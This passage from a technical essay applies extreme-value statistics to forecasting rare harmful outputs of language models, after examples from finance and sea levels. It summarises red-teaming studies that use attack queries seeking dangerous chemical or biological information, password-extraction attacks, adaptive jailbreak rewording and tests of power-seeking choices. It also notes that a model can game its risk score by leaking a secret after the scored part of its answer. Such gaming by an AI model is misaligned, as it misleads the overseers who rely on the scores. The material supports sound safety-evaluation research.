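A second analysis in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* tests estimates against later losses. It uses eight years of data, about 2,000 days, to estimate the loss exceeded on 1 percent of days, then counts how many later losses exceed that estimate. The window then moves forward by a year and the procedure repeats. With $k = 50$, the extrapolation ratio is 2.5. On average, 4.15 losses exceeded the estimate in the following year, against an expected 2.5. Over the following eight years, the average was 36.2, about 1.8 times the expected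 20.

The estimates did badly mainly because markets have calm and turbulent periods, and a calm window gives a poor forecast for a turbulent one. The estimate from 2000 to 2007 should have been exceeded two or three times in 2008, but 27 losses exceeded it. The power law was not the main problem, since the sample quantile, which involves no extrapolation, did just as badly, with averages of 4.19 and 36.8.

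The usual remedy is to model the volatility first. A time-series model predicts each day's volatility from recent days, and the Weissman formula is applied to the losses divided by that prediction. Multiplying the result by the next day's predicted volatility and adding the predicted mean gives the next day's 1 percent loss. The table compares the two approaches when the window moves forward daily. The last column gives the share of 2,000-day test periods in which a statistical test rejected the 1 percent rate, which should be about 5 percent for a correct method.

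| Method | Exceedances in 250 days (expected 2.5) | Exceedances in 2,000 days (expected 20) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw losses, Weissman | 3.64 | 27.7 | 57% |
| Raw losses, sample quantile | 3.70 | 28.2 | 68% |
| Volatility model, Weissman | 2.78 | 22.1 | 15% |
| Volatility model, sample quantile | 2.81 | 22.8 | 16% |
| Volatility model, Weissman with bias-corrected slope | 2.71 | 21.4 | 5% |

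Modelling the volatility removes most of the error, and correcting the slope removes a little more. But this method forecasts only one day ahead. A regulator who wants a capital requirement that holds for many years still needs the long-run quantile, and the raw-loss estimates of that quantile failed.

Turbulent periods also make large losses cluster. The extremal index, whose reciprocal is the average number of extreme observations in a cluster, is about 0.2 for the S&P 500, so extreme losses come in groups of about five on average. The 300 largest losses may therefore represent only about 60 separate episodes. Thinning the data by removing large moves within twenty trading days of a larger one raised the index to only 0.44, whereas independent data would give 1.

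### Held-out tests and their reach

A researcher can test a longer extrapolation by fitting the tail on a small part of a record, predicting a level that is extreme for that part, and counting how often the rest of the record exceeds it. *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (2020) proposes comparing estimators this way, using different subsets of the data. Validating on the larger part gave smaller errors than the paper's alternative design.

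Splitting the record at random gives both parts the same mixture of conditions, so it tests only the extrapolation. Splitting it by date, as in the S&P 500 analysis, also tests whether later conditions resemble earlier ones, so a failure may come from the extrapolation or from a change in conditions.

The developer could fit the tail on 500 of the 5,000 prompts, with $k = 50$, and predict the score that one prompt in 450 exceeds. About ten of the other 4,500 prompts should score higher. The extrapolation ratio is 45, much larger than in the S&P 500 test. A single split can reveal only a large bias, because even with an exact Pareto tail, noise in the fit alone could move the expected count from ten to anywhere between about 3 and 30. Dividing the prompts into ten groups of 500 and fitting on each in turn would average out some of this noise and make a consistent bias easier to see.

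A test at a ratio of 45 falls far short of the ratio of 20 million needed to test the one-in-a-billion score. Testing the 1-in-10,000 level for a dike with ten expected exceedances would take 100,000 years of tide records.

Longer records also cover more change in sea level and tides. Dillingh and colleagues describe an earlier study that found the more common high-water levels of 1971–1980 to be considerably higher than those in the official post-1953 report, mainly because of relative sea-level rise and larger tidal ranges. They therefore converted all their data to 1985 conditions, so their estimates apply to the coast as it was in that year.

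## Experiments on language models and forecasts for billions of queries

Tide and flood records grow one year at a time, but a developer can generate new test queries much faster. The developer can therefore fit a tail on a small set of queries and check the forecast on a set hundreds of times larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind, mostly on Claude models from the AI company Anthropic.

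### From pass or fail to elicitation probabilities

A standard safety test samples one answer per query and records whether it is harmful. If 1,000 queries all pass, the results are identical and have no spread from which to measure a slope. If each of the ten riskiest queries had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the test would still record no failure among them 99 percent of the time, so it would hardly distinguish this model from one that never fails.

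Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. This probability differs between queries even when all of them pass. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

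Sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues compute the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model but ignores other wordings of the same content. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They modify the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample $r$ answers $x_j$ from the modified model, and correct for the change:

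$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of an answer under the original and modified models, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, each estimate applies to only one query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes precise estimates for individual rare events from forecasts of when rare failures will appear at scale.

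### A score without an upper limit

A developer cannot apply the Weissman formula directly to elicitation probabilities because the formula can give values above 1. For example, with 5,000 queries, $k = 100$, a threshold of 0.01 and a slope of 0.5, it gives the one-in-a-million query an elicitation probability of 1.41.

Jones and colleagues avoid this by transforming the elicitation probability $\pi$ into a score with no upper or lower limit:

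$$\psi = -\log(-\log\pi).$$

| Elicitation probability π | −log π | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | −3.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 4.60 |

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the exceedance probability is a straight line:

$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

To fit the line, they take the ten highest scores from an evaluation set of $m$ queries and regress the logarithm of each score's estimated exceedance probability on the score. The estimated probability for the $i$-th highest score is about $i/m$. For a deployment of $N$ queries, they extend the line to an exceedance probability of $1/N$, read off the score and convert it back into an elicitation probability.

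They call this the Gumbel-tail method, because the largest values from a distribution with such a tail follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three possible limits in extreme value theory. They expect this limit by analogy with training. When a language model is trained for longer, the logarithm of its average log loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Trying more queries is also a search for a better result, so the best $-\log\pi$ might fall in the same way. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but it still has to be tested on data.

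### The same line as Weissman's

The Gumbel-tail forecast is a Weissman-type extrapolation. The derivation here is not from Jones and colleagues, but it takes only a change of variable. Let

$$Z = \frac{1}{-\log\pi},$$

so that $\psi = \log Z$. The straight line then becomes

$$P(Z > z) = e^{b}\,z^{a},$$

which is a Pareto tail with tail index $\gamma = -1/a$. Extending the line to probability $1/N$ gives $(e^bN)^{\gamma}$ as the forecast of $Z$, a power of the deployment size, just as in the Weissman formula. Starting from the same data, Weissman's version would be

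$$\hat Z = Z_{(k+1)}\,d^{\,\hat\gamma}, \qquad d = \frac{kN}{m}.$$

Jones and colleagues fix $k$ at 10 and fit their line by least squares, so it passes through the mean of the ten points, whereas Weissman's line passes through the threshold and usually has the Hill slope.

In terms of the elicitation probability, Weissman's version is

$$-\log\hat\pi = \left(-\log\pi_{(k+1)}\right)d^{-\hat\gamma}.$$

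Suppose that among 1,000 queries the 11th highest elicitation probability is one in a billion, and the estimated tail index of $Z$ is 0.1. For a deployment of 90,000 queries, $d$ is 900 and $-\log\pi$ falls from 20.7 to 10.5, so the riskiest query should produce the behaviour about once in 36,000 attempts. For a billion queries, $d$ is 10 million and $-\log\pi$ falls to 4.1, so the riskiest query should produce the behaviour in about 1.6 percent of attempts.

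For any positive slope, this forecast tends to 1 as $d$ grows, which may be wrong. If no query can have an elicitation probability above 0.3, $Z$ cannot exceed 0.83 and has no power-law tail. If elicitation probabilities instead have a smooth, positive density up to 1, the tail index of $Z$ is 1, because $-\log\pi$ is close to $1-\pi$ there. An evaluation set in which every elicitation probability is below one in a million can't distinguish these cases, because they differ in a part of the tail that the set doesn't reach.

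### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

In the main experiment, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and tested two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores $\psi$ in the evaluation set, which treats $-\log\pi$ as lognormal.

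The experiments forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold chosen between 0.1 and 0.9. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once. The experiments also gave a model many system prompts (standing instructions from the company that deploys it) and forecast how likely it would be to choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice questions.

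| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail (orders of magnitude) | Average error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful text | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful key words | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful text | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, and the lognormal fit did so in 72 percent.

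The lines may have fitted about equally well despite the very different errors of 1.7 and 0.06. If a forecast gets $-\log\pi$ wrong by 20 percent, it is off by 0.06 orders of magnitude for an elicitation probability of 0.5 and by 2 for one of $10^{-10}$. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the same misfit in $\psi$ causes an error in $\log\pi$ roughly proportional to the size of $\log\pi$. A developer therefore cannot apply an average error from one behaviour to another whose probabilities are much smaller.

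Behaviour frequency is closest to the tail probability in the running example. The forecasts covered only levels that fewer than one query in $m$ exceeded, so most evaluation sets contained few or no such queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries and true frequencies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, noise in a line fitted to ten points should alone produce average errors of about 0.3 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. The observed average error of 0.76 is in that range. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many evaluation sets, the error fell to about 0.4. The remaining error is mostly bias, so adding more evaluation sets would reduce it only slightly.

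Errors also did not grow clearly with distance over the tested range. For the worst query and 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error was 1.29 orders of magnitude for deployments of 10,000 and 1.21 for deployments of 90,000. (The second figure is less certain, since 100,000 queries allow only one such split per topic.)

A smaller experiment measured the behaviour more realistically by sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key word. With deployments of up to 10,000 queries, the forecast for the worst query was off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, against 0.47 when the highest value in the evaluation set was used as the forecast. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75 percent of the time. Such a warning helps a developer who has seen no serious failure decide whether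 to test further.

### Overestimates that grow with distance

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. This choice was correct 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent when it made a difference of more than two orders of magnitude. The forecasts in this experiment tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

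Schwarzer and Niekum explain the bias without assuming any curvature in the tail. The method regresses log probabilities on scores and then solves the fitted line for the score. When the points are noisy, this gives a steeper line than regressing scores on log probabilities. The probabilities that the method assigns to the scores also contribute to the bias. For ten points from an exactly straight tail, the slope is on average 1.32 times the true one.

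Their formula for this bias can be applied to other deployment sizes. Measured on the scale of $\psi$ against the expected highest deployment score, the average overestimate is about

$$\gamma\left(0.06 + 0.32\log\frac{N}{m}\right).$$

The bias is $1.5\gamma$ when the deployment set is 90 times as large as the evaluation set, and $4.5\gamma$ when it is a million times as large. In the second case, the average forecast for a billion queries is the highest score to expect from about 90 billion. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail. The Hill slope also avoids the bias, because the Hill estimate averages $\gamma$ for an exact power law.

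### How much further is a billion?

Jones and colleagues could not test their forecasts on billions of queries, but they argue that forecasts at that scale require "only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten on that plot, about three times the distance from 1,000 to 90,000.

The earlier formula, $\sqrt{(1+(\log d)^2)/k}$, gives the standard error of the log probability. With $k = 10$ and a one-in-a-billion target, $\log d$ is 16.1 and the standard error is 5.1, even with the Hill slope.

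For large $k$, the least-squares slope has twice the variance of the Hill estimate. Both are averages of the same scaled gaps $E_i$, but least squares gives the $i$-th gap a weight of $\log(k/i)$ instead of 1. These weights average 1 and their squares average 2, which doubles the variance. The table shows the resulting 95 percent factors for the estimated frequency, assuming an exact power law and 1,000 evaluation queries.

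| Target | log d | Standard error, Hill slope | 95% factor, Hill slope | 95% factor, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 90,000 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 71 | about 260 |
| 1 in a billion | 16.1 | 5.1 | 22,000 | about 900,000 |

These factors are rough because ten observations are too few for large-sample formulas. The true penalty for least squares is probably higher. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the total error for 44 evaluation and 891 deployment queries. Subtracting the bias and the randomness of the deployment set leaves a variance of about $7.8\gamma^2$ from the fitted line, while the Hill slope would contribute about $2.9\gamma^2$.

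The same noise affects the forecast for the worst query. In the example with a tail index of 0.1, the Hill estimate has a standard error of 0.032. The forecast for the one-in-a-billion query was 1.6 percent, but its 95 percent range runs from about 1 in 75,000 to 22 percent. Extending the forecast to a billion queries therefore turns a usually informative range into one that covers almost every outcome a developer would want to distinguish.

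The obstacle here is the use of only ten observations, and a developer can use more. With the top 2,000 scores from 100,000 evaluation queries, the 95 percent factor for the one-in-a-billion frequency would be about 2.1. But curvature is more likely to distort a slope estimated from the top 2 percent, and Jones and colleagues used only the very highest scores because those are most likely to follow the line.

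### Tests with other prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The score was the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest score were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

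This error is an underestimate, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that their queries on each topic all came from the same instruction to the same model, while real prompts are a mixture of many kinds. If a rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest and the evaluation set contains none of it, the forecast covers only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum call the resulting error the occupancy term and separate it from sampling noise and curvature.

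In a constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts came from an automated attack that was far more effective than the others. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. Fitting a different curve to the 44 scores doesn't help, because none of them comes from that attack. The developer's 5,000 prompts would probably also lack a kind of prompt that makes up one in 100,000.

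Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small and a large part and used the forecast error as a training loss. In the password example, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. Training requires deployment-scale data of the relevant kinds, and a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password after the part of its answer that the score covers. A separate check of longer answers found no such leaks.

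The deployment sets in these tests were only about 8 to 20 times as large as the evaluation sets. When the fit used the ten or fifty highest scores, the extrapolation ratio was a few hundred.

Angell and colleagues tested a still shorter step. They had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, estimated the elicitation probability of all 7,725, and put a random 30 percent in the evaluation set and the other 70 percent in the deployment set. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, their estimate of the chance that at least one of $N$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

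$$1 - F(\tau)^N.$$

This estimate agreed well with the deployment set, but that set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The estimate also uses no fitted tail, so for any $\tau$ above the highest value in the evaluation set, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the estimated chance is zero, however large $N$ is.

Nearly every request in the deployment set had a paraphrase in the evaluation set, because the 25 paraphrases of each request were split at random. The chance that all 25 landed in the deployment set is $0.7^{25}$, or about 1 in 7,500. Keeping all versions of a request in the same set would have tested whether the estimates carry over to new requests.

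The largest extrapolation ratio in these experiments is about 9,000, for the forecasts from 100 queries to 90,000. The ratio for the developer's one-in-a-billion score is 20 million.

### Expected failures among a billion prompts

Suppose the developer counts any prompt that scores above 44,700 as a failure. The fitted line puts the probability at one in a billion, so among $N$ = one billion prompts the expected number of failures is

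$$\lambda = N\hat p = 1.$$

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to convert a measured failure rate into an expected number of incidents. It also shows that the ratio between two models' expected incidents depends on what counts as a failure, such as whether garbled answers are included.

An expected number of 1 does not make a failure certain. If failures are independent, the number that occur follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, or 63 percent. The 95 percent factor for this probability was 27, which gives the following range:

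| Estimate | Expected failures in a billion prompts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.037 | 4% |
| Fitted line | 1 | 63% |
| Upper limit | 27 | nearly 100% |

The sample provides almost no information about whether any failure will occur, but it provides more about whether there will be thousands, provided that the power law continues. If the tail index instead rose to 1 beyond a score of 1,000, as in the earlier example of a bend, the expected number of failures would be 45.

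A developer who doesn't trust the power law can use only the fact that none of the 5,000 prompts failed. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit

$$p \le \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 5,000 prompts the limit is 0.0006, or up to 600,000 failures in a billion. This bound requires the test prompts to be independent and to come from the same source as future prompts, but it requires no assumption about the tail. The upper limit from the fitted line is about 22,000 times lower, entirely because of the assumed shape of the tail. To lower the zero-failure bound to 27 in a billion, the developer would have to test 111 million prompts without a failure.

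Larger tests help, but they have the same limit at lower probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which measures how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts, loses resolution when events become rare enough. The paper also lists several recent methods that search for or oversample dangerous inputs. These methods can estimate much smaller probabilities than counting occurrences can, if they reach the kinds of input that cause the behaviour.

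### Worst-query and aggregate risk

The developer's example treats each prompt as either a failure or not. With elicitation probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, a query that fails today may pass tomorrow, and there are two different risks to forecast. The worst-query risk is the largest $\pi_i$. The aggregate risk is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-\pi_i) \approx 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\right).$$

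The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is negligible. If each of a billion queries has a one in 100 million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is 10 and at least one is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high although no query routinely produced the harmful text.

The relevant risk depends on who is sending the queries. The aggregate risk describes harmful answers that users receive when they send each query once, but someone trying to get a harmful answer can repeat the same query. At an elicitation probability of 1.6 percent, about 43 attempts give an even chance of success.

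The two forecasts also depend on different parts of the distribution. When ordinary queries contribute most of the sum, the evaluation set measures their average directly and little extrapolation is needed. But a few dangerous queries can contribute most of the sum instead. Suppose one query in a million has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and every other query has a probability of one in 100 million. A billion queries then produce about 510 harmful answers, 500 of them from the rare queries. A sample of 5,000 queries would include none of the rare ones 99.5 percent of the time.

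To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulated a deployment. They drew most elicitation probabilities from the evaluation set and used the fitted line to draw those rarer than one in $m$. They tested deployments of up to 500,000 queries, but sampled these queries with replacement from a set of about 100,000, so the larger tests contained no rarer kinds of query than that set.

### Paraphrases, changing use and adaptive users

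Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when this is false. Angell and colleagues found that even paraphrasing a request could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, for Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million for the original request to 19 percent for the most harmful of 25 versions.

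If users reword their requests at random, the developer can include paraphrases in the evaluation set and count the extra attempts in $N$. But paraphrases of one request are near-duplicates, so the usual standard error is too small.

A user who learns from refusals is harder to model, because they keep the wordings that come closest to working and change the rest, which makes dangerous queries more common than in any fixed sample. When one of these queries works, the user may publish it and thousands of others may send it, so a query that was one in a billion last month can become one in a million without any change to the language model.

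Ordinary changes in use can also make a forecast wrong. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the severity of factual errors by 21 open-weight models on a scale from 0 to 4. It fitted an exponential tail to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for only four. The slopes for easy and hard questions were nearly the same on average, but errors of every severity were more common on hard questions. This is modest evidence about tails, because the scale is short and bounded and language models did most of the scoring, but in general a tail can rise without its slope changing. If a change in use doubled all of the developer's risk scores, the slope would remain 0.5 and scores above 44,700 would become four times as common.

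Comparing the old and new prompts as a whole may not reveal such a change. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback-Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance and still differ by any chosen amount at the one-in-$N$ level, if $N$ is large enough. Their construction adds a group of much riskier queries that makes up two in every $N$, which for the developer would be two prompts in a billion.

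A limit on how much more common high scores can become is more useful. If scores above any given high level are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the expected number of failures is at most $\rho$ times as large. With $\rho = 10$, the developer's upper limit rises from 27 failures to 270. The developer would have to justify $\rho$ from knowledge of the users, since the 5,000 prompts contain no information about it.

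Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast from real queries. This would detect a gradual change in use, but it would detect a shared attack only after people had started sending it.
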